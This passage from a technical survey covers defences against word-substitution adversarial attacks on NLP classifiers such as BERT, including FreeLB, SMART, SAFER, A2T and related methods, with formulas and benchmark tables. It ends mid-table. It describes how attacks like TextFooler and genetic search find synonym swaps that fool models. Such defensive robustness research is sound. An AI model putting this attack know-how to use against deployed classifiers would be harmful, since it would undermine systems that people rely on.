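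Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, start at a random point in this region. They draw the words' weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Its parameters determine whether most of the weight tends to fall on one word or spreads evenly over all the words. Several small gradient steps then adjust the weights to make the correct label less likely, and the network trains on every point along the way. To classify a text after training, they draw 16 random versions of it, classify each, and average the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones.

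During training, Zhou and colleagues extend the hull to synonyms of synonyms. Suppose an attacker replaces "beautiful" with "pretty", and "cute" is a synonym of "pretty" but not of "beautiful". The classifier will draw points around "pretty", some of them towards "cute", a direction that the hull of "beautiful" doesn't cover. Removing this extension lowered accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack from 75.4% to 30.4%, a larger drop than removing any other part of the method caused. Removing the gradient steps lowered it to 40.8%, and classifying a single random version instead of averaging lowered it to 66.0%.

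Dong and colleagues object that the gradient steps can turn a point near one word into a mixture of several, which no attacker could type. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination, penalizes such mixtures throughout the search. It calculates the weights by applying softmax to unrestricted numbers $\hat{w}$, which keeps every point inside the hull, and then solves

$$\max_{\hat{w}}\ \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid v)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid \hat{v})\,\big] - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(w_i), \qquad H(w_i) = -\sum_j w_{ij}\log w_{ij}$$

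The first term rewards points that change the model's prediction, measured by the same divergence as in virtual adversarial training. The second is the average entropy of the weights over the $n$ words of the text. With three synonyms, the entropy is 1.10 for equal weights, 0.39 for weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and zero when all the weight is on one word. The search takes ten gradient steps. Training then minimizes the divergence together with the ordinary loss on the original text.

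The penalty helped most against PWWS. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 increased a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 61.6% to 75.7% under that attack, but only from 75.1% to 78.2% under the genetic attack. Raising $\lambda$ further to 15 lowered accuracy under the genetic attack, which Dong and colleagues attributed to a search so focused on single words that it misses strong perturbations.

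They compared perturbation sets by training the same kind of LSTM on IMDB in several ways. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ball around each word (best radius tried) | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| Box, with interval bounds | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| Actual words chosen by HotFlip's gradient score | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
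| Hull, with the sparsity penalty | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

The ball gave little protection, as expected from its geometry. The hull's lead over HotFlip's replacements was much larger for a convolutional network under the genetic attack, with 78.2% accuracy compared with 51.2%. On SNLI's short sentences, the hull beat the box by only about one point under the genetic attack, and the box was slightly more accurate on clean text. The hull methods also provide no proof of robustness.

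Zhou and colleagues report 80.5% accuracy under the genetic attack for an LSTM on IMDB, with a clean accuracy of 88.2%. Both papers report 64.7% for the box method under this attack, so their results for it seem comparable. On that basis, the two hull methods seem about equally robust, and Zhou and colleagues' version loses less clean accuracy. The two papers' PWWS results are not comparable, because the box method scores 72.2% in one and 59.6% in the other. The random draws may also make Zhou and colleagues' method look more robust than it is, since noise in the classifier's outputs can hide the small gains that guide an attack.

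Both methods can also be applied to BERT, but the results are less impressive. On IMDB, Dong and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but its clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. On SNLI, Zhou and colleagues kept BERT's clean accuracy at 89.3%, about one point below normal training, but its accuracy under their strongest version of the genetic attack was 61.6%, only 3.4 points higher than with ordinary adversarial training on replaced words.

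Hull training also changes the embeddings. A point in the hull depends on all the synonyms' vectors, so each training step adjusts every vector with nonzero weight. In ordinary adversarial training, only the vector of the word in use changes. Dong and colleagues tested how much of the protection lies in the vectors by copying them into a new LSTM, freezing them, and training the rest normally. The new network was 73.4% accurate under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% with standard GloVe vectors.

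### Voting over random substitutions

SAFER obtains a certificate for BERT by treating the model as a black box. It randomly replaces the words of a text many times, classifies each version, and returns the most frequent label. Each word's replacements come from a set of up to 100 words, including synonyms of synonyms.

The certificate depends on how much these sets overlap. If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym whose set shares 98 of the same 100 words, 98% of the random draws stay the same, and the votes can shift by at most 2 percentage points. For an attacker who may change every word, SAFER certifies the correct label $y$ if

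$$g(x,y) - g(x,y') - 2q > 0, \qquad q = 1 - \prod_i o_i$$

Here $g$ is a label's share of the votes, $y'$ is the runner-up, and $o_i$ is the smallest overlap between word $i$'s set and the set of any of its synonyms. If the vote is 80% to 20%, five words have an overlap of 0.98, and the rest have complete overlap, then $q$ is about 0.10 and the condition holds with a margin of 0.41. With 50 such words, $q$ is 0.64 and the condition fails. If a word and all the words linked to it through synonyms number fewer than 100, they share one set, so their overlap is complete. SAFER estimates the votes by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance, such as 1%, of being wrong.

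With SAFER, BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. A convolutional network reached 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for the interval method of Jia and colleagues on the same synonym list. On Amazon reviews, the convolutional network reached 24.92% with SAFER and 14.00% with the interval method. Larger sets of replacement words overlap more but add more noise. Allowing 1,000 replacements per word instead of 100 lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy on IMDB from 88.09% to 67.54%. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticizes SAFER for linking unrelated words and reports a comparison in which SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as robustness rose.

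Wang and Wang's Random Substitution Encoding also trains a network on texts with a random share of the words replaced by synonyms, but it does not certify robustness. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar baseline, which replaces every word with a random synonym in both training and use and combines the predictions. An LSTM with this defence was 89.7% accurate on clean IMDB reviews, but only 8.1% accurate under their strongest genetic attack. The baseline chooses only from each word's own synonyms, so an attacker who changes a word also changes the set of possible replacements. SAFER mostly prevents this by using larger, shared sets.

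### The attacker's word list

All these defences except augmentation with a particular attack require the defender to know in advance which replacements the attacker may use. Jia and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues all based their lists on the one that Alzantot and colleagues built for their attack. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, both attacks used replacements from the list used in training. SAFER also assumes a known table of synonyms.

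A proof of robustness needs a definite set of texts, just as a proof for images needs a definite radius, and the problem is hard even when the set is known. Jia and colleagues trained against every neighbour on their list but allowed the attacker only those that a language model scored as plausible in context, so the training covered more substitutions than the attacker could use.

The list of permitted replacements omits many real synonyms and includes words that are not synonyms. Outside the one huge group, 79% of the words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary have no permitted replacement. In their sample attacks, "worst" becomes "toughest", "incredible" becomes "unthinkable", and "till" becomes "unless". Training a classifier to ignore such differences probably causes some of the loss in clean accuracy.

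An attacker can also take synonyms from a different dictionary than the one the defence used. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on an undefended BERT, replacements from HowNet did far more damage than neighbours from adjusted word vectors, the kind these defences use. A certificate for a list of such neighbours doesn't cover replacements found only in HowNet. SAFER suggests handling words outside the list by adding an "unknown word" token to every synonym set, though it calls this solution naive. FreeLB and related methods need no list because they train on perturbations within a ball around the embeddings.

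## FreeLB, SMART and adversarial fine-tuning in embedding space, 2019–2023

By 2019, researchers usually built text classifiers by fine-tuning, which meant taking a model such as BERT, already trained on a large body of unlabelled text, and training it briefly on a labelled task. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily overfit a few thousand labelled examples, so several groups returned to the embedding perturbations that Miyato and colleagues had used as a regularizer in 2016. These groups again mainly wanted higher scores on ordinary test sets. In the FreeLB paper, Zhu and colleagues write that they set aside the security benefits of adversarial training to study its effect on accuracy.

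### FreeLB step by step

The name stands for "Free Large-Batch". Let $X$ be the embeddings of a text and $\delta$ a perturbation of the same size, whose length may be at most $\epsilon$. As in the 2016 method, this limit applies to the whole text and not to each word. For every batch of training examples, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation $\delta_0$. Each of its $N$ coordinates is a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, divided by $\sqrt{N}$, which gives a starting length of about $0.58\,\epsilon$. Set the running total $g_0$ to zero.
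2. Run the network on $X + \delta_{t-1}$ and backpropagate the loss. This produces one gradient for the parameters and another for the perturbation.
3. Add a share of the parameter gradient to the running total:
$$g_t = g_{t-1} + \frac{1}{K}\,\nabla_{\theta} L(\theta,\,X+\delta_{t-1},\,y)$$
4. Move the perturbation a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If it is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it to that length:
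$$\delta_t = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\,X+\delta_{t-1},\,y)}{\|\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\,X+\delta_{t-1},\,y)\|_F}\right)$$
5. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once, with learning rate $\tau$: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau g_K$.

In the two-number example from the earlier sections, suppose the text is the single word "beautiful", at (0.80, 0.30), with a radius of 0.10 and a step of 0.06. The perturbation starts at the random point (0.02, −0.01), and the loss always rises fastest in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). The first step moves the perturbation to (−0.016, −0.058), inside the ball. The second moves it to (−0.052, −0.106), where its length of 0.118 exceeds the radius, so the projection shrinks it to (−0.044, −0.090). With $K = 3$, the network is trained on the points (0.82, 0.29), (0.784, 0.242) and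 (0.756, 0.210).

With $K = 3$, the third ascent step has no effect on the parameter update, because the algorithm adds the parameter gradient to the running total before it moves the perturbation. The update therefore uses gradients from one random perturbation and two adversarial ones.

### What the reuse of gradients saves

Ordinary fine-tuning needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. FreeLB with $K = 3$ needs three of each, so it takes about three times as much computation. Standard PGD training with three steps needs three of each to find the perturbation and one more of each to train on the perturbed input.

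FreeLB avoids the fourth pair by using parameter gradients that PGD discards. Computing the gradient for the embeddings requires backpropagation through every layer of the network, and the same pass can produce the gradients for those layers' parameters with almost no extra computation. PGD uses only the gradient for the perturbation until its search is over, while FreeLB averages the parameter gradients from all three points, as if the batch had contained three perturbed copies of each text.

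An earlier method for images, free adversarial training (FreeAT), also reuses these gradients, but it updates the parameters after every ascent step. Each new perturbation then comes from a gradient computed for parameters that the update has already changed. Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but learned from about ten times as much text. On CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, RoBERTa scored 67.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, 68.8 with FreeAT, 69.7 with PGD and 71.1 with FreeLB. (The CoLA score is a correlation multiplied by 100.)

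Dropout creates a similar mismatch because it switches off a random part of the network on each forward pass. Each ascent step would then attack a slightly different network, and a perturbation that harms one might not harm the next. Zhu and colleagues therefore draw one dropout mask per batch and keep it for all $K$ steps. The table gives median scores from five runs of RoBERTa on three small GLUE tasks. RTE tests inference and MRPC tests whether two sentences are paraphrases.

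| Fine-tuning | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 67.6 | 90.7 |
| FreeLB, new mask at each step | 87.1 | 69.3 | 90.9 |
| FreeLB, same mask throughout | 88.1 | 71.1 | 91.4 |

Keeping the mask helped on all three tasks. The evidence is clearest on CoLA, because the improvements on RTE and MRPC were smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

### SMART: smooth predictions and cautious updates

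Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, added two penalties to the fine-tuning loss. One makes the model's predictions less sensitive to perturbed embeddings, and the other discourages large changes from one update to the next. The first part minimizes

$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big) + \frac{\lambda_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|_{\infty} \le \epsilon} \ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta)\big)$$

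where $x_i$ is the embedded text, $f$ gives the predicted probabilities, $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda_s$ sets the weight of the penalty. The function $\ell_s$ is the symmetrized KL divergence:

$$\ell_s(P,Q) = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

If a perturbation changes a prediction from 90% positive to 60% positive, the two divergences are 0.23 and 0.31, so the penalty is 0.54. The penalty doesn't use the correct label. The method is virtual adversarial training with a symmetric divergence, applied to a pre-trained model.

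Jiang and colleagues perturbed each coordinate of an embedding by at most 0.00001 and took a single ascent step. In BERT-tiny, the two closest token embeddings differ by 0.030 in their most different coordinate, which is 3,000 times as much. Unless the embeddings of larger models are packed far more tightly, these perturbations don't come close to another token's embedding.

The second part, Bregman proximal-point optimization, chooses each new set of parameters by solving

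$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{F}(\theta) + \mu\,\mathcal{D}(\theta,\theta_t), \qquad \mathcal{D}(\theta,\theta_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta_t)\big)$$

The penalty limits parameter changes according to how much they alter the model's predictions on the training texts. Even a large change incurs no penalty if the predicted probabilities stay the same. Jiang and colleagues intend this to preserve what the model learned in pre-training.

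In practice, SMART replaces $\theta_t$ in its penalty with a moving average of past parameters, $\tilde\theta_t = (1-\beta)\theta_t + \beta\tilde\theta_{t-1}$, with $\beta$ at 0.99 early in training and 0.999 later. It also takes only one gradient step per round instead of solving the minimization fully. The average is essential with a single step, because the original penalty has zero gradient at $\theta = \theta_t$, where the step starts, and so could not influence that step.

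Jiang and colleagues tested each part by removing it from SMART. The results are for BERT on the development sets of five GLUE tasks.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | Without the smoothness penalty | Without the proximal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
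| MRPC (F1) | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

The smoothness penalty accounts for most of the gain on MNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs. On RTE, which has only 2,500, either penalty alone provides nearly all of the gain. The proximal penalty involves no perturbations, so the 7.3 points it adds on RTE by itself do not come from adversarial training. With so little data, any method that restrains fine-tuning may help.

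### ALUM, TAVAT and CreAT

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) moved the perturbations into pre-training in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*. BERT learns by predicting masked words in a text, and their method, ALUM, adds a penalty when a perturbation changes those predictions. They prefer this to raising the loss on the masked word itself, since another word would often have fitted the gap equally well. Training consists of 500,000 ordinary steps followed by 500,000 adversarial ones. An adversarial step needs two more forward passes and one more backward pass than an ordinary one. They compared ALUM with a BERT that received 1.6 million ordinary steps in about the same time, which implies that each adversarial step took as long as about 2.2 ordinary ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, the ALUM model scored 85.8% on MNLI and the longer-trained BERT 85.0%. Liu and colleagues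 dropped SMART's proximal penalty because it required a lot of computation and starting with ordinary training made it largely unnecessary.

In FreeLB, all the words of a text share one budget, and the perturbation starts from fresh random noise each time. *TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020) changes both. It keeps a table with one perturbation for every token in the vocabulary. When a token appears in a new text, the search starts from its stored perturbation and then replaces it with the result. TAVAT also scales each token's perturbation by its length relative to the longest one in the text. If three tokens have perturbations of length 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, the scaling factors are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the search concentrates on the tokens that matter most to the loss. TAVAT still limits the perturbation over the whole text, and it also keeps a second, FreeLB-style perturbation. On CoLA, BERT scored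 62.0 with both changes, 60.3 without the stored perturbations, 59.5 without the token-level scaling and 57.5 without either. Adding the table to BERT's embeddings before ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on RTE from 63.5% to 72.0%, and even a table learned on CoLA raised it to 70.0%.

CreAT, from Wu and colleagues, changes the target of the attack. A fine-tuned model consists of a pre-trained encoder, which turns the text into vectors that reflect each word's context, and a small, newly trained classifier on top. Wu and colleagues found that on some tasks, ordinary adversarial perturbations fooled the classifier while barely changing the encoder's output. On HellaSWAG, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, they changed it no more than random noise did. CreAT therefore looks for

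$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{D}\big[q(y \mid x),\,p(y \mid x+\delta,\theta)\big] - \tau\,\mathcal{S}\big[h(x,\theta),\,h(x+\delta,\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the prediction error. In the second, $h$ is the encoder's output and $\mathcal{S}$ is the cosine similarity between its clean and perturbed versions, so a larger $\tau$ favours perturbations that disrupt the encoder. Without the first term, accuracy on MNLI was 83.5%, compared with 84.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 85.3% for the full method.

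### The intended result: higher GLUE scores

The SMART and TAVAT papers report the same baseline scores for BERT on the GLUE development sets, so their results can be compared. The FreeLB figures come from Li and Qiu's rerun, which did not use dropout.

| BERT fine-tuned with | MNLI | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 84.5 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 92.9 |
| FreeLB | 85.3 | 70.0 | 58.9 | 93.4 |
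| SMART | 85.6 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 93.0 |
| TAVAT | 85.7 | 74.0 | 62.0 | 93.7 |

The gains are largest on RTE and CoLA, which have the least training data. On the official test sets, FreeLB raised BERT's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised RoBERTa's score less, from 88.5 to 88.8, using an ensemble of seven FreeLB models for each task. These results surprised researchers because adversarial training of image classifiers usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Liu and colleagues suggest that perturbed embeddings may stay closer to natural data than perturbed pixels do, but they leave the analysis to future work.

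The gains did not extend to every kind of task. On five harder tasks, including reading comprehension, dialogue and commonsense reasoning, Wu and colleagues measured an average score of 56.3 for BERT, 56.4 with FreeLB, 56.2 with SMART and 58.3 with CreAT. On the reading test RACE, FreeLB lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.8%. They also compared adversarial perturbations with random ones. Adversarial perturbations did better on MNLI, with 85.2% against 84.1%, but on AlphaNLI, another reasoning task, both gave 64.9%.

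### What the original papers tested for robustness

All five papers also claim that their methods make models more robust. Most of the supporting tests use fixed sets of difficult examples that were not designed to fool the new models.

| Method | Robustness tests in the main experiments | Text attack run on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | Gradient attack on the embeddings | None |
| SMART | Adversarial NLI | None |
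| ALUM | Adversarial NLI, Adversarial SQuAD, HellaSWAG | None |
| TAVAT | TextFooler on IMDB | TextFooler |
| CreAT | Adversarial NLI, Adversarial SQuAD, AdvGLUE | None |

To test FreeLB, Zhu and colleagues ran 2,000 steps of PGD on the embeddings and measured how much the loss rose. They used only examples that all the models classified correctly, and chose each radius so that a reference model would still be right everywhere inside the ball. On RTE, the median rise was 0.00051 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00030 for FreeLB. These rises correspond to a drop in confidence in the correct label from roughly 99.96% to 99.90% for the ordinary model and to 99.93% for the FreeLB model. FreeLB made the loss flatter around these examples, but neither model came near a mistake, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that succeed. The flatter loss did not always improve accuracy. On MRPC,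 FreeLB had the smallest rise but scored 91.2, compared with 91.7 for the ordinary model.

Adversarial NLI is a 2019 inference dataset whose examples people wrote in three rounds, trying to fool a model that became harder to fool each time. RoBERTa with SMART reached 57.1% on the test set. The size of the improvement is unclear because the table in the SMART paper lists RoBERTa's test score as 53.7%, while the text reports a gain of 7.4 points, which implies a baseline of 49.7%. Liu and colleagues claim a gain of 7.3 points over the 49.7% baseline and list 53.7% as the development set score. Their BERT experiments are easier to interpret because they trained all the models themselves. BERT scored 47.4%, the longer-trained BERT 47.8%, and ALUM 50.1%.

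Adversarial SQuAD tests reading comprehension with distracting sentences inserted into passages. On its harder version, ALUM raised BERT's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 54.0 to 60.4. Longer ordinary training raised it to 56.2. Liu and colleagues also count HellaSWAG as a robustness test, though Wu and colleagues treat it as a test of commonsense reasoning.

AdvGLUE is closer to the attacks described in earlier sections, since it includes GLUE examples with altered words as well as altered sentences and examples written by people. Wu and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, FreeLB raised BERT's average on the AdvGLUE development set from 35.4 to 37.6 but lowered its score on the sentiment task SST-2 from 32.3 to 31.6. Additional pre-training with CreAT gave an average of 39.1.

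A better pre-trained model can improve such scores more than adversarial training does. On the AdvGLUE test set, RoBERTa with SMART averaged 52.0, while DeBERTa, a newer model, averaged 59.1 without adversarial training. CreAT raised DeBERTa's average to 61.1, although accuracy on the RTE portion fell from 78.9% to 72.0%. The examples in a fixed test set aren't chosen to target the weaknesses of the model being tested, so even a high score doesn't show how many errors a search against that model could find.

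Li and Qiu ran such a search. TextFooler reduced the accuracy of their TAVAT model on IMDB to 15.8%, compared with 13.6% for BERT. The attack had to change 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1%, and used 2,093 queries per review instead of 1,134. These differences would be a real obstacle for an attacker, but the comparison is doubtful because the BERT figures come from Jin and colleagues, who reported a clean accuracy of 90.9%, whereas Li and Qiu measured 95.0% for their own BERT on IMDB. Li and Qiu also give the TAVAT model a clean accuracy of 98.9% in this comparison and 95.7% elsewhere in the paper. On the reported figures, the attack's success rate fell only from 85% to 84%.

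None of the main experiments tested the trained models with a genetic search, PWWS, BERT-Attack, HotFlip or character edits, or with an attack designed to defeat the defence. Liu and colleagues cite TextFooler's success against BERT as a reason for their work, but they did not test ALUM against it. Zhu and colleagues justify attacking only the embeddings by arguing that such an attacker is strictly stronger than one limited to text, because it can make changes that no text could produce.

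That would be true if the perturbation could be any size, but in one of their checks the radius was limited to 1% of the combined length of a text's embeddings. In a 20-word text whose word vectors all have the same length, replacing one word with another at a cosine similarity of 0.7 moves the input by about 17% of that combined length, far beyond the limit. Later comparisons, which also introduced the variant FreeLB++, were the first to test these methods systematically against such replacements.

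## Running text attacks inside the training loop, 2020–2022

FreeLB roughly triples the computation needed for fine-tuning, but the model never trains on an altered sentence. To train on altered sentences throughout, the algorithm has to keep attacking the model during training. Jia and colleagues had rejected this as too slow in 2019. Over the next two years, several researchers reduced the computation the attack requires or measured how much the extra computation helps.

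### Where the time goes

In tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler needed 1,134 queries per IMDB review, with reviews averaging 215 words. About 215 of these queries rank the words by deleting each one in turn, and the other 919 or so test candidate replacements. TextFooler also checks sentence meaning with a second neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which runs at least once for each of those 919 queries but isn't included in the query count.

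The table estimates the computation needed for one pass through 25,000 reviews. It assumes that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, and that the model trains on both the original and the altered text. The lower query count comes from *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022), where TextFooler changed fewer than 15% of the words on average.

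| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1 |
| Three-step embedding perturbation (FreeLB) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 3 |
| TextFooler, 611 queries per review | 15.3 million | 50,000 | 206 |
| TextFooler, 1,134 queries per review | 28.4 million | 50,000 | 380 |

By this count, TextFooler uses 69 to 127 times as much compute as FreeLB, even excluding the sentence encoder. The true figure changes during training, because an attack needs more queries as the classifier becomes harder to fool.

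### A2T: one gradient to rank the words

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed an attack called A2T ("Attacking to Training") to reduce these costs. It ranks the words with a single forward and backward pass instead of one forward pass per word. The importance of word $x_i$ is the size of the loss gradient at its embedding $e_i$:

$$I(x_i) = \big\|\nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y)\big\|_1$$

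If a word is split into several word pieces, A2T averages over them. It then visits the words in order of importance and tries up to 20 precomputed neighbours of each. The classifier still has to run on every candidate that passes the checks.

A2T checks similarity with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that needs about a tenth of the memory of the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can take up 9 GB of GPU memory. Yoo and Qi found that the attack and the training did not fit together on one GPU, so A2T generates its examples before each pass through the data rather than before each update. The examples therefore target a slightly outdated version of the model.

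TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. Ranking words by gradient reduced this to 8,760 seconds, and the complete A2T attack took 5,988. At these speeds, attacking 25,000 reviews would take 120 hours with TextFooler and 42 hours with A2T. Yoo and Qi give no total training times.

Replacing the ranking method halved the time, although ranking accounted for only a fifth of the queries in Jin and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because stricter rules leave fewer candidates to test, so ranking makes up a larger share of the queries. When Yoo and colleagues applied strict rules to Yelp reviews of about 150 words, using neighbouring words as replacements, ranking by deletion took 189 queries and ranking by gradient took 55. Their success rates were nearly equal, at 33.7% and 33.2%.

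A2T saves further time by attacking only part of the data. Training begins with one ordinary pass, followed by three adversarial ones. Each adversarial pass adds altered texts equal to 20% of the training set, or 4,000 for the 20,000 IMDB reviews that Yoo and Qi used. Raising the share above 20% did not make the model more robust. A2T also limits the attack to 200 queries per text during training, compared with 2,000 or more in the tests, and allows it to change at most 10% of the words, according to the appendix to *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*.

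The 20% counts only successful attacks, so reaching it takes more attempts and the saving shrinks as the model improves. A2T succeeded on 42.9% of test reviews against an ordinarily trained BERT, and at that rate 4,000 successes take about 9,300 attempts. It succeeded on 12.7% against the finished model, so the same number of successes would take about 31,500 attempts, more than the number of reviews available.

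### Attacks that A2T did not train on

Yoo and Qi also tested A2T-MLM, a variant that takes its replacement words from BERT's masked-word predictions. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of four other attacks on BERT classifiers of IMDB reviews. BAE, like BERT-Attack, uses BERT to suggest words.

| Attack | Ordinary training | A2T | A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 66.0 | 88.2 |
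| PWWS | 87.5 | 70.9 | 87.1 |
| BAE | 60.5 | 46.7 | 52.4 |
| Particle swarm | 43.8 | 16.5 | 29.9 |

Given clean accuracy of 94.0% for ordinary training and 94.5% for A2T, these rates imply that A2T raised robust accuracy under TextFooler from about 14% to 32%, though most attacks still succeed. The tests' limit of 5,000 queries probably explains part of the large improvement against particle swarm optimization, since this search averaged more than 20,000 queries per successful attack on Yelp reviews in Yoo and colleagues' experiments.

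The gains were much smaller on short texts. On the film-review snippets, A2T lowered TextFooler's success rate only from 91.6% to 90.6%. On Yelp, the success rate rose from 55.9% to 57.9%.

The A2T model looks far more robust when tested on examples that fooled another model than when attacked directly. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered and that had fooled the ordinary BERT, and the A2T model classified 94.0% of them correctly. When they used TextFooler to find new alterations against the A2T model itself, the attack succeeded on 66.0% of the reviews.

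A2T improved clean accuracy in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, by at most about half a point. A2T-MLM lowered it in all eight, by up to 3 points on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suggest that BERT proposes words that fit the context but change the meaning, in which case the model trains on texts with wrong labels. With RoBERTa on IMDB, however, A2T-MLM was the better defence against TextFooler, reducing the attack's success rate from 95.2% to 72.9%, while A2T reduced it only to 82.4%.

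### Fast gradient projection: scoring the synonyms too

A2T uses the gradient only to decide which words to try first. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) also uses it to choose the replacements, which removes the separate forward pass for each candidate. The method scores each synonym with HotFlip's linear estimate, which is the length of the gradient multiplied by the distance the replacement moves in the gradient's direction (the "projection" in the method's name).

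In the two-number example, the gradient at "beautiful" is (−0.3, −0.4), with length 0.5. Moving to the synonym "pretty", at (0.50, 0.05), covers 0.38 in the gradient's direction, and multiplying this by the gradient's length gives a score of 0.19. "Lovely" scores −0.015, so the method chooses "pretty". It finds the best synonym for every word, replaces the word whose best synonym scores highest, and computes a new gradient. It repeats this until it changes the prediction or reaches its limit.

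The method attacked 200 news items from AG News in 8 seconds on a convolutional network and 29 seconds on an LSTM. A greedy search that queries the classifier for every synonym took 276 and 643 seconds. At these speeds, attacking all 120,000 AG News training items once on the LSTM would take about five hours instead of four and a half days. The method reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 37.5%, making it stronger than the greedy search (45.5%) but weaker than a genetic attack (30.0%) that took 965 seconds.

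For training, Wang and colleagues generate examples against the current model and minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta,x,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta,x_{\mathrm{adv}},y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|F(x) - F(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big\|$$

where $F$ gives the network's raw scores for the labels. The last term penalizes differences between the scores for the original and altered texts. The convolutional network then had an accuracy of 88.0% under the genetic attack, compared with 30.0% after ordinary training and 75.0% after adversarial training without the last term. Its clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.8%. The interval-bound method of Jia and colleagues reached 86.0% under the same attack, with a clean accuracy of 89.4%.

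These results look much better than A2T's, but the experiments differ. Wang and colleagues tested robustness on only 200 texts per dataset and used no pre-trained models such as BERT. Their networks have one vector for each word, so the displacement from a word to its replacement is always well defined. With word pieces, a replacement may contain a different number of pieces from the original, so the two can't be compared directly using a gradient score.

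### Generating attacks once or throughout training

Morris and colleagues trained BERT on film-review snippets together with 7,382 altered versions that TextFooler had generated in advance. The resulting models were about as robust as models trained only on the original snippets. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) compared this offline augmentation with online augmentation, in which half of every batch consists of new attacks on the current model.

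Ivgi and Berant ran the similarity checks before training instead of during it. They tested every single-word replacement for part of speech, fluency and meaning, and stored the ones that passed. The attack can then combine any of these, changing up to 10% of the words, without running another model. The combinations go unchecked, so they asked 25 graduate students to label samples. The students correctly labeled 98% of the original IMDB reviews and 96% of the attacked ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, their accuracy fell from 89% to 83.5%.

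Their attack uses best-first search, which can return to an option it has passed over. Suppose a classifier gives a review a high probability of being positive, and two possible replacements lower this to 0.60 and 0.65. Greedy search takes the first, and fails if no further change to that version brings the probability below 0.50. Best-first search keeps a list of every version it has tested and always continues from the one with the lowest probability. If no change to the first version succeeds, it goes back to the version at 0.65, where a second replacement might lower the probability to 0.40.

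The search also saves queries by choosing a position first and then a word for it. An average IMDB review has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so testing every replacement takes about 350 queries per step. Testing one random synonym at each position, and then all the synonyms at the best position, takes about 101.

Ivgi and Berant also tried random sampling as an attack. The offline version adds several random permitted variants of each text to the training data, without running the classifier to choose them. The online version draws 1,000 variants of each text and keeps the most damaging one. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the slowdown relative to ordinary training in brackets. The classifiers are BERT for SST-2 and IMDB and a large RoBERTa for BoolQ. A text counts as robust only if TextFooler and best-first search both fail to change the classifier's prediction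 within 2,000 queries each.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
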